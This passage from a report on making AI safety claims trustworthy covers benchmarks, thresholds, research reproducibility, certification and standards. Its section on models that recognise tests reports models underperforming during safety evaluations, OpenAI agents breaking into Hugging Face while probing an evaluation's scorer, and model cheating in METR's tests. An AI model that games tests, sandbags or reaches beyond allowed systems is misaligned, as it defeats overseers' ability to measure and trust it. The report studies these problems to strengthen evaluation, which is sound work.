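The refusal rates differ by less than 20 points, but the last column varies by a factor of about 800. The last two entries in that column differ from the figures Yu and colleagues published, about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, because those don't follow from the paper's formula and inputs. Correcting them reverses the order of the two categories. Readers can find this error only because the paper gives its formula and inputs.

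Multiplying a benchmark result by exposure brings it closer to a safety claim, but the result then depends as much on the users as on the model. Yu and colleagues also tested chatbots on invented conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the "good" mark 12.5 percent of the time. The estimated potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The harm estimate helps a health authority decide where to look first, but the 12.5 percent rate is more useful to a parent choosing between the two. The grading was also uncertain, since the language model that graded the answers agreed exactly with an expert on 77 percent of a sample of only 30.

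### Thresholds that developers set themselves

An engineer can work out the threshold for the factory's detector from the tolerable rate of injury. General-purpose models have no agreed equivalent, so their developers set their own thresholds. OpenAI, for example, grades dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and in September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

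A conclusion about a model's safety can depend on how the threshold is worded. In its June 2026 system card, the report it publishes with a new model, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true only because of where Anthropic set the threshold, and another developer could set it elsewhere. A developer can also change what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards.

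A statement that a model is below a threshold is not yet a safety claim in this report's sense, because it describes what the model can do and gives no rate of harm in stated conditions. It also rewards poor testing, since a developer that makes a half-hearted attempt to draw out a dangerous ability will probably find nothing, and the model will look safer. By contrast, if the detector's maker stages only 50 entries, it can't show a low miss rate, so the lack of evidence counts against the product. The NAAIMES guidance warns that weak prompting can lead testers to underestimate what a model can do. A standard for such claims would need to make developers report how hard they tried, including the number of attempts, the tools they gave the model and whether they switched off its safeguards.

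The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning that the test itself is sound and that its results carry over to real conditions. These requirements help a checker judge the evidence for a claim, but not whether the developer's threshold is strict enough. MLCommons's director, Rebecca Weiss, called for a broad group of people to agree on what is "good enough" at a February 2026 panel in India, recorded in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026).

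### Models that recognise a test

A light curtain responds the same way whether a test rod or a worker breaks its beam, but a language model may pick up cues in a prompt that suggest a test and behave differently. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report points to evidence that some models are beginning to underperform during safety testing.

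Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 100 requests of some kind, but recognises 90 percent of test prompts as tests and answers all of those safely. The measured rate of harmful answers will be about one in 1,000. A larger test would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure, so the 3/n rule for failure-free trials does not guard against this error.

Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. The NAAIMES guidance recommends reporting any such signs, but says that their absence doesn't rule out awareness and that measuring awareness the model doesn't express is an open research problem. Prompts drawn from real conversations would be harder to recognise as tests, but using them raises privacy problems.

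Standardising a test could make it easier for a model to recognise the test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and fully reduced pollution only during the test. The engineers could write that software because the test followed a fixed, published pattern. A language model could learn to do the same without anyone intending it, because descriptions of well-known tests can end up in its training data. A standard could reduce this risk by fixing the rules for generating prompts but requiring new prompts for each test.

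Models that act as agents can also interfere with the test. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Procedures before thresholds

These weaknesses are the best argument for waiting. A committee that adopted today's benchmarks could give official standing to tests that contain broken tasks, don't clearly define what they measure, and use questions that models have already seen. Developers would then train their models to pass those tests, and changing the standard would take another round of votes. Yu and colleagues warn that a strong benchmark score can create a false sense of security, and making the benchmark an ISO standard would probably strengthen that false sense of security.

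At the Indian panel, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models, argued for starting to standardise anyway. He said that standards for the process of managing risk can last, while specific evaluations change as models improve. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind gave the more practical reason that regulators already refer to standards that nobody has written. Both speakers represent companies that would have to comply, and a process standard suits such companies because it sets no numerical threshold that their models could fail to meet.

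Their argument still holds for reporting. A committee could already require a developer to name the exact model version, publish the scoring rule, state how many attempts it made, give an uncertainty interval with every score and keep the full records for an outside checker. It could also require developers to write down their plan before testing, so that they couldn't run ten tests and publish only the best one. These requirements don't depend on whether a particular benchmark is good, and many of them would help expose a bad one.

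For the factory's detector, standards writers could go further. The miss rate is well defined, TS 4213 covers much of the statistics, and IEC 61508 provides a way to set the target. They still need rules for the test material that specify who enters, in what clothes and posture, and in what light. Those rules are hard to write, but machinery committees ordinarily do this kind of work.

For chatbots, even the choice of test procedure can decide the result. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a result of either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on whether cheating counted as failure. A standard can require developers to publish the result under each rule, as METR did, instead of picking one.

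## What would researchers have to do differently?

Some of the obstacles to trustworthy safety claims are in how researchers work and what their fields reward. A standard can require a developer to state uncertainty and test conditions, but machine-learning researchers can usually publish a paper without doing either. The National Academies committee found that the machine-learning and safety-engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures, which they must reconcile before machine learning can reach its potential in physical systems.

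### Two sets of habits

Suppose a machine-learning researcher and a safety engineer both work on the factory's detector. The researcher designs a new network and tries to beat the best published average score on a shared dataset. The engineer lists the ways the arm could hurt someone, writes a requirement for each and asks how every part could fail. She distrusts any part whose behaviour she can't trace to a requirement.

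They also disagree about what makes a design good. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, told a webinar that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a level of safety, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that works in all environments (Frueh). If a detector worked only with the camera at four metres, the researcher would be disappointed, but the engineer would bolt the camera at four metres.

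The researcher's habits make sense given what conferences reward. The number of papers at five leading AI conferences grew about tenfold between 2014 and 2024, and acceptance depends partly on luck. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, two groups of reviewers judged the same submissions and disagreed on 57 percent of the papers accepted. An author therefore probably gains more from submitting another paper than from spending an extra month on testing.

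*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes other habits that a safety engineer would dislike. Researchers need much less evidence to publish a positive result than to overturn one. New methods are often no better than old ones once researchers tune the old ones as carefully. For 36 percent of NeurIPS submissions in 2019, researchers said that error bars did not apply to their results. Only 9 percent of submissions were mainly theoretical, so theoretical papers account for at most a quarter of those answers.

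Reviewers may also discourage careful data collection. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) covers 10,405 submissions to natural-language-processing conferences. Submissions with new data had an acceptance rate about five percentage points lower than the rest. Those papers may have been weaker, or reviewers may value models over data. Either way, a researcher who spends a year photographing crouching workers takes a career risk that one who designs a new network avoids.

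### What a paper would have to contain

A paper could supply much of the evidence for a later safety claim if its authors made six changes. The examples are for the factory's detector.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Report the worst conditions as well as the mean | Miss rates for crouching people and for the night shift |
| State the operational domain | Camera height, lighting, adults on foot, and anything the authors did not test |
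| Give the uncertainty | A confidence limit on each miss rate, and the variation between training runs |
| Keep a hidden test set | Someone else holds the final entries and limits the number of attempts |
| Publish failed replications | A second laboratory's result, even if it is worse |
| Record where the data came from | Which factories, on what dates, who labelled the pictures, what they threw out |

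The first change depends on the third, because the worst result among many conditions can look bad by chance. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of entries in every condition, and researchers test 20 conditions with 100 entries each. At least one condition has about an 80 percent chance of showing three or more misses, which is at least three times the true rate. Researchers who report the worst condition should therefore say how many entries it had, and test it again with new ones before concluding that the detector is weak there.

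A hidden test set also loses its value if people can use it repeatedly. If 100 teams submit models that are all 90 percent accurate, and each is tested on the same 1,000 hidden pictures, the top score will be about 92.4 percent by luck, assuming that the models' errors are independent. On a leaderboard, that would look like progress. Whoever holds the pictures has to limit the number of attempts or replace the pictures.

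Failed replications matter because success can depend on help from the original authors. Pineau and colleagues cite a study in which a researcher tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5 percent. He reproduced 85 percent when the authors helped him and 4 percent when they didn't reply. Authors who expected their results to hold up may have been more willing to help, so the difference probably overstates how much their help mattered. But an independent checker can't rely on help from someone who has changed jobs, so the written record has to be enough.

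### What the NeurIPS checklist achieved

NeurIPS tried to change such habits in 2019. It expected researchers to release the code for accepted papers on new algorithms, but did not require it. It also invited volunteers to reproduce results and made every author complete a checklist on data, error bars and computing resources.

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about 74 percent. The checklist can't account for all of this increase, because ICML, another large conference, reached 67 percent in 2019 by encouraging code, before it had adapted the checklist. Only 34 percent of NeurIPS reviewers found the checklist answers useful. About 40 percent of authors said they had provided code at first submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5 percent of those papers. For the rest, either the code was missing or no reviewer noticed it. Pineau and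 colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected quality.

Magnusson and colleagues found signs of improvement in language research, which adopted a similar checklist in 2020. Papers reported eight of ten items more often than 50 papers from 2018 had. But researchers had checked the older papers by hand, while the newer figures came from authors, who may have overstated how much they reported. Reporting barely changed over the following year.

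Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model read 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024. Among the papers with experiments, the share that released code and used open data rose from 11 to 64 percent. The researchers compared how fast seven kinds of documentation improved at five conferences before and after each introduced a checklist or, in one case, an optional statement. Improvement was faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, and the rise in openness had begun years before the checklists.

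This evidence does not prove that checklists do nothing. Improvement has to slow as a practice becomes universal, and 91 percent of papers already used open data by 2024. ICML had only two years of data after its checklist began. At NeurIPS, which adopted the first of these checklists, five of the seven trends sped up, though that could easily be chance. The largest change was in descriptions of hardware, which an author can add in a sentence without changing the experiment.

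Coakley and colleagues also estimated that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 percent, but their estimate rests on an earlier attempt to reproduce 22 papers. Six of the seven papers with both code and data were reproducible, so the true rate for such papers could be anywhere from about 49 to 97 percent. The gains may not last. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for making results easier to verify, the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences it covers, including NeurIPS and ICML.

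NeurIPS has since made the checklist stricter. Organisers reject papers that omit it and publish the answers with accepted papers, according to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. In 2024 the conference also tested a language model that compared authors' answers with their papers and suggested corrections, as *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes.

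Publishing checklists has not made every researcher fill them in carefully. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the public checklists from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. About 45 percent of the explanations for a "no" were empty or at most ten words long. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, the answers contradicted each other. For example, researchers reported that they had used no datasets or similar materials, then that they had documented them. Length is a crude test, since a short explanation such as "Not applicable to our work" may be true, but the contradictions are harder to excuse.

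*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) says that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". Somebody who invented the results could easily complete one. With surgical checklists, which studies credit with reducing deaths, a member of the team reads the items aloud while the others can still stop the operation, but an author completes a paper's checklist alone, after the experiment is over.

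The volunteer replications come closer to an independent check. In 2019, participants from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 NeurIPS papers, and the organisers put the reports online regardless of the results. In 2026 this yearly challenge becomes an official NeurIPS track, where researchers present accepted replications alongside other papers (*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026)), so a failed replication has some career value.

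### Medicine's reporting guidelines

Medicine has had reporting rules for longer. CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials, dates from 1996. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, which introduced an extension called CONSORT-AI in 2020, says CONSORT has substantially improved trial reports. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a review of 65 later trials, found that the median trial reported 90 percent of the CONSORT-AI items.

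That figure is high, but only 10 of the 65 trial reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI, and only 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Researchers may have been following habits from the older CONSORT guidelines. They often left out the algorithm's version and details of access to the system or its code. Without the version number, readers cannot tell whether the trial tested the product now on sale.

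TRIPOD+AI instead covers studies that develop or test models for predicting a diagnosis or outcome. Adherence is much lower. In a review of COVID-19 models, *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, the machine-learning studies met an average of 28 percent of the TRIPOD+AI items, while studies using conventional statistics met 38 percent of the items in the older TRIPOD. The gap is hard to interpret because the checklists differ, and many of the studies probably came out before TRIPOD+AI did. A review of 28 studies on cancer and sexual health, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, found average adherence of 60 percent.

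Which items studies omit matters more than how many they omit on average. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 64 had a score for how well the model ranked patients, but only 38 reported calibration and only three tested the model on patients as they arrived. In Kopanitsa's four hospital systems, calibration worsened sooner and more than ranking did, so about half of the sepsis studies omit the measure most likely to worsen first. Confidence intervals are also scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of joint-replacement research, cites a check of abstracts in which fewer than one in five gave performance with a confidence interval, and the share did not rise over time.

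Trials may do better because they are expensive, need approval in advance and have had a familiar checklist for decades. By contrast, one doctoral student can build a prediction model from an old hospital database. If that explanation is right, a new guideline will have little effect until journals reject papers that ignore it.

### What safety engineers would have to change

The National Academies committee wants a new engineering discipline in which machine-learning researchers consider whole systems and safety engineers accept what is distinctive about learned components. The change may be harder for safety engineers than it sounds, because an engineer trained on DO-178C expects traceable code rather than test statistics.

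A safety researcher would have to accept a well-designed test as evidence and learn enough about models to judge it. She should ask whether the developer chose the stopping threshold after seeing the results, whether pictures of the same worker appear in both the training and test sets, and whether the network has learned to recognise orange vests rather than the people wearing them. A code review would not reveal any of these faults.

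Safety engineers could also learn from how machine-learning researchers studied conference checklists. The evidence that the checklists work is poor, but researchers collected, published and debated it within a few years. Graydon and Holloway found little such evidence for software safety standards. If a standards committee published its reasons for each requirement and released anonymous audit results, outsiders could study IEC 61508 as Coakley and colleagues studied NeurIPS.

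### Courses, conferences and near misses

The committee proposes graduate courses that combine machine learning, system safety, security and cooperation between people and machines. It also wants regulators trained to question what firms tell them. Students can check published results as part of their courses. Pineau and colleagues found that participation in the 2019 replication challenge was often highest where professors made it a course's final project. A teacher could have students reproduce a published detector and then write a hazard analysis for a factory that wants to install it.

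Joint conferences would bring researchers who attend NeurIPS or ICML together with engineers from particular sectors. The committee mentions the Conference on Robot Learning as an existing example. These meetings probably won't change much unless a paper that carefully measures an unexciting failure earns as much credit there as one that presents a new model.

Incident reporting could change more. The committee wants regulators to require firms to report regularly to an independent, publicly funded body on crashes and near misses caused by deployed systems misreading their surroundings. The body would analyse the causes and publish its findings, and firms would have to upgrade systems already in use. Civil aviation has long worked this way. In the factory, if one missed entry in twenty puts someone in danger, a firm that reports only the dangerous ones leaves out 95 percent of its evidence.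 Reports would also give researchers realistic test cases.

Firms may hide near misses if they fear lawsuits, so the rules would need to protect people who report honestly. In 2023 the ACM, a professional society for computing, called more broadly for a safety culture. *ACM Pushes For Safety Culture In Algorithm Design* (Curry, 2023) notes that the ACM cited aviation and medicine as models, where managers invest in collecting data after a mistake. Such an appeal would probably do more if it came with a duty to report.

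### Taking part in standards work

Practitioners have asked for clearer standards. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with certification experts, developers and employees whose work an AI system would affect. The employees mainly wanted to be involved in development, to see for themselves that the system worked. The paper describes the most thorough existing guide, a German catalogue of over 100 pages, as cumbersome for developers. It proposes four short documents, on the intended use, the data, the model and its operation, and tests them on three projects. Separate documents suit the way developers work, and an auditor could compare them across firms. But developers fill them in themselves, so the documents have the same weakness as a checklist until someone checks the answers.

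Researchers could improve such documents by joining the committees that write standards, but they have little incentive to. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, and the seven parts of IEC 61508 cost far more than a textbook, so a student may never read the rules that her detector will have to meet. A project can take three years, during which a colleague could publish several papers. The finished standard doesn't name its authors, which makes it hard to list as an achievement. We can only guess how much each of these obstacles deters researchers, but universities and funders could remove some of them by paying for access and travel and by counting committee work in promotions. Committees could also publish their test methods for free, since a method that few researchers can read will seldom appear in their papers.

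### When the duties should begin

Many researchers would object that exploratory work should not require safety paperwork. Most papers never lead to a product, and a student testing an idea on small animal pictures has no hazards to analyse. Paperwork also costs a small laboratory more, relative to its budget, than a large company. Magnusson and colleagues warn that overly prescriptive rules could stifle research communities whose methods the organisers don't know well. In their data, authors in linguistic theory and cognitive modelling marked about a third of the checklist items as not applicable. The empty answers at EMNLP also suggest that when a conference asks everybody about risk, many people stop taking the question seriously.

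The reply is that the duties should begin when someone makes a safety claim. The student with the animal pictures owes her readers only an honest experiment. If she writes that her detector is safe to use around people, she also owes them a domain, a worst-case miss rate and a confidence limit. If a firm sells her published model as a machine guard, the firm is making the claim and has to produce the evidence. The review that the committee proposes, similar to that of the ethics boards that approve experiments on people, would apply before a group deploys machine learning in a safety-critical system.

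This rule has two weak points. First, papers often make claims by implication, for instance by calling a method "robust" and mentioning self-driving cars in the first sentence. Reviewers could ask authors to support such sentences or delete them. Second, some evidence can't be collected later. A firm can retest an old model, but it can't find out who labelled the training images or which ones were discarded if nobody wrote it down. It is therefore worth requiring everyone who releases a model or dataset to record where the data came from, how they divided it and which version they tested. This takes an afternoon if done while the work is fresh.

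## Does certification make a safety claim more likely to be true?

Suppose the firm that sells the factory's detector keeps excellent records. An outside certifier inspects them and issues a certificate, which the firm shows the factory's owner. What she can conclude from it depends on what the certifier examined.

| Type of certificate | What the assessor examines | What it supports | What it can miss |
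|---|---|---|---|
| Process certificate | The firm's procedures, records and staff | The firm works the way its procedures require | A bad detector made by the book |
| Product certificate | One version of the product, using a set test | That version passed that test | Later versions, and conditions outside the test |
| Review of a safety argument | The maker's reasoning and evidence | An outsider found no serious gap | False evidence, or a hazard that nobody listed |

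### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's processes. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the organisation's policies and objectives for AI and its processes for achieving them. According to ISO (2025), these processes cover risk, data quality, security, ethics, and the validation and verification of algorithms. An auditor therefore checks whether the organisation has a procedure for testing its models and follows it.

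The retrained detector that missed four times as many people at night could pass such an audit. The auditor would correctly find that the firm had logged the retraining, repeated its usual test of 30,000 entries and had a second engineer sign the result, even though the fault had gone unnoticed. The certificate gives no miss rate for any version of the detector. If the firm builds its product on another company's language model, the certificate covers how the firm manages that model, not how the model behaves.

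ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to the rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Its clauses cover auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, liability, follow-up visits and the withdrawal of certificates. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that a new certification market needs its own criteria for auditors' competence. One annex sets requirements for audit time, without which certifiers could compete on price by offering shorter audits. These rules should make audits by different certifiers more alike, but the audits still assess the organisation.

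A certifier can also use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as one part of a scheme for certifying AI products, to avoid repeating checks. The rest of the scheme would have to include tests of the product.

Certifiers have tried to write such product schemes. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, worked with Johannes Kepler University Linz on a catalogue for auditing machine-learning applications, which Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) describe in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*. The catalogue covers software, data, required performance, data protection and ethics, and warns auditors of common mistakes. For example, a developer with few pictures of crouching workers may copy them to balance the data. If she does this before separating the training and test pictures, copies of the same picture can end up in both sets, and the test result will look too good.

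An auditor who catches that mistake improves the evidence for the claim itself, which a check of procedures might not do. But Winter and colleagues limited the catalogue to low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They considered fully autonomous robots in workspaces shared with people "still some time away from certification".

### Do certified firms do better?

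The best evidence on process certificates comes from older standards. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted it were much less likely to go out of business than similar ones that didn't, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, so a large effect on injuries would have been surprising.

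OHSAS 18001, a safety standard published in 1999 and since succeeded by ISO 45001, required firms to manage workplace health and safety systematically but set no maximum injury rate. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' private records for 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. To separate this selection effect from the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group.

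Suppose, using invented figures, that injuries fall from 5 to 3.6 per 100 workers at certified sites and from 5 to 4.5 at matched uncertified sites. Injuries at the certified sites fell by 28 percent, but they would probably have fallen to 4.5 without certification. Compared with that figure, the reduction is 20 percent. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated a reduction of the same size for all injuries and illnesses, and 24 percent for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work. The method can't rule out every other explanation, since a new manager who cares about safety might both seek a certificate and reduce injuries in other ways.

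*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found practically no improvement in safety after Danish workplaces were certified. The study followed 805 workplaces with certified safety management and 12,297 without it from 2010 to 2018. Two years before certification, the certified group's rate of severe accidents was already 14 percent lower than the uncertified group's. Three years after certification, it was 15 percent lower. Dyreborg and colleagues couldn't tell whether safer workplaces chose to seek certificates or whether workplaces improved while preparing for the audit. Two years is a long time to prepare, so self-selection seems the more likely explanation. The confidence intervals run from about 3 to 25 percent lower, so they don't rule out a modest further gain.

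Selection can also make certified firms look worse. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used interviews with managers to compare 1,898 certified firms in Spain with 3,249 uncertified ones. Certified firms had fewer minor and serious accidents per employee, but neither difference was statistically significant. Their rate of fatal accidents was about 13 times higher (0.586 per 1,000 employees against 0.046), and that difference was significant. Certification almost certainly didn't cause the extra deaths. It was more common in industries with worse accident records, where customers and regulators watch firms more closely, and a comparison at a single point in time can't separate the effect of the industry from that of the certificate.

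*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) reported better safety after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a problem in one part spreads quickly to others. That is encouraging for complicated systems, but the study covered factories rather than software.

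Even the 20 percent estimate is small compared with the tenfold difference in allowed failure rate between adjacent safety integrity levels. A certificate that reliably cut failures by 20 percent would be worth having, but it couldn't replace measuring the failure rate.

### Selection helps the buyer, not the lawmaker

A certificate can be informative even if certification does not improve any detector. Suppose half of all suppliers sell a reliable detector, and 60 percent of those suppliers obtain a certificate, compared with 20 percent of the others. Three-quarters of certified suppliers then sell a reliable detector. The factory's owner is right to prefer certified suppliers, whatever the reason for the difference.

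If a law required every supplier to hold the same certificate, and nearly all of them could obtain it, only half of the certified suppliers would have a sound detector. The certificate would no longer distinguish those suppliers from the rest, so the law would improve safety only if the audits changed what firms did or stopped bad firms from selling. Voluntary schemes are therefore a poor guide to what a mandatory one would achieve.

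State inspections are a closer comparison. California's workplace safety agency chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random, so selection couldn't explain the results. According to ISHN's *Workplace safety inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson found that these inspections reduced injuries and their costs, with no detectable harm to the firms' profits. But a government inspector looks for hazards on the site and can impose a penalty, while a management-system auditor mainly checks whether the firm's system works as the standard requires.

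### The implants nobody tested

The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that the European certification system had approved. In 2010, French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. About 300,000 women in 65 countries may have been affected, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*. A French court convicted the founder and several managers of fraud.

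PIP had appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design of the implants and carry out surveillance, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An auditor could do all three without cutting open an implant that had been supplied to a hospital.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the directive then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, but did require them to act if they received evidence that a device might not comply (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). An auditor who announces every visit and looks mainly at documents is unlikely to find such evidence when the manufacturer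 is committing fraud.

Of the four tests of a trustworthy claim, PIP's most clearly failed the one for relevant evidence. An orderly quality system and an acceptable design were weak evidence about the gel in the implants on sale. The claim also wasn't true of the product in use, because the implants that patients received differed from the approved design. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. An equivalent check on the factory's detector would be for an assessor to copy the software from a customer's computer, without warning the firm, and test that copy.

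### The aircraft whose maker did much of the checking

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS had no learned component, and it did what its designers had specified.

The American regulator, the FAA, delegates part of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer because it has too few specialists to check everything and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. On the MAX, Boeing employees did much of the checking while their employer wanted the aircraft on the market.

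During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA staff responsible for the safety assessment didn't know about the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulator session. A US House committee investigated the crashes and reported in 2020 that it had found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this result.

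The independent check failed here and missed two other faults. The assumption about pilots contradicted evidence that Boeing already had, and the early safety analysis described a weaker MCAS than the one that flew. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules, partly by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf.

AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate, because a developer's staff know a model far better than an outside inspector does. The 737 MAX case is a reason to let those staff run tests but to have someone else choose the tests, see every result and learn of every change to the model.

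### Who pays the assessor?

The maker usually chooses the certifier and pays its fee. The firm that profits from the product therefore bears the cost, but a strict certifier may lose the client to a lenient one. The general rules for certifiers remove one conflict of interest by forbidding them to sell management-system consultancy, but still allow the maker to pay the certifier.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally hired and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution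 limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

A measurement can be repeated only if two people can measure the same quantity. An inspector can return to a chimney and take another reading, and a second assessor could stage new entries to test the factory's detector. But the second assessor would find it hard to check another assessor's opinion that a firm manages AI risk "appropriately".

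Accreditation bodies are the usual safeguard against weak certifiers, and they can assess certifiers using ISO/IEC 42006. Because they sample a certifier's work rather than re-examine every client, they are better at finding a generally careless certifier than a single bad certificate.

Liability gives certifiers another reason to be careful, but it works slowly and unevenly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, while France's highest civil court confirmed in May 2023 that TÜV Rheinland was liable for failing in its duties of control, care and vigilance. The company therefore faced different financial risks in the two countries for the same certificate. In January 2026, more than 15 years after the discovery, a court in Toulon ordered it to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to the Spanish news agency EFE. PIP was insolvent, so the certifier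 was the party with money left to pay.

### Audits against what?

In 2026, several initiatives turned to outside auditors for AI. Illinois's SB 315 is a measure to require audits, and California's registry is for AI auditors. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not enforceable in court.

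A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company didn't write. No equivalent rules exist yet for the safety of a general-purpose model, so the result of an AI audit depends on which criteria the auditor uses. One option is to audit the developer against its own safety framework. This can show whether the developer kept its promises, but the developer can pass by promising less.

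Another option is ISO/IEC 42001, which the developer didn't write alone and which auditors can already apply using ISO/IEC 42006. But a dangerous model could still pass if the developer managed it well. The same is likely true of EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for the AI Act. Auditors could also check test reports against the measurement practices that the government AI institutes recommend, but someone would still have to decide which results are acceptable.

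A registry makes it easier to find an auditor and, if the entry rules are strict, to avoid an incompetent one. It could do more if the state assigned auditors from the list at random and published their reports, because researchers could then compare auditors and see whether some passed nearly everyone.

### What it would take to find out

There seems to be no study yet of whether firms certified to ISO/IEC 42001 make safer AI systems. The standard dates only from 2023, and a bigger obstacle is that data on harms are scarce. The studies of OHSAS 18001 relied on injury records that employers and insurers already kept. Few comparable records exist of detectors that miss people, and fewer still of chatbots that give dangerous advice.

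For detectors, the study is feasible. Suppose uncertified suppliers' detectors miss one entry in 10,000, and certification reduces misses by 20 percent, the effect Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for injuries. Each factory would record about one miss a year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 350 factory-years of data in each group, for example 175 certified and 175 uncertified factories over two years. They would need more if factories differed greatly. They would also need data from before certification, to avoid crediting it with the lower miss rates that better suppliers had already achieved.

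## Who writes the standards, and what force does the law give them?

A firm that ignores a newly published standard usually breaks no law, but the standard becomes harder to ignore when other people rely on it. The factory's owner could write IEC 61508 into her contract for the detector, so that the supplier would owe her damages for departing from it. If the arm injured someone, a court could treat the standard as evidence of what a careful supplier would have done, though following it might not be a complete defence. Regulators refer to standards too. The FDA, for example, keeps a list of standards it recognises, and a device maker can declare that its product conforms to them.

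The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires a country that regulates a product to base its rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. A standard that a committee approves in Geneva can therefore shape the law of a country that voted against it.

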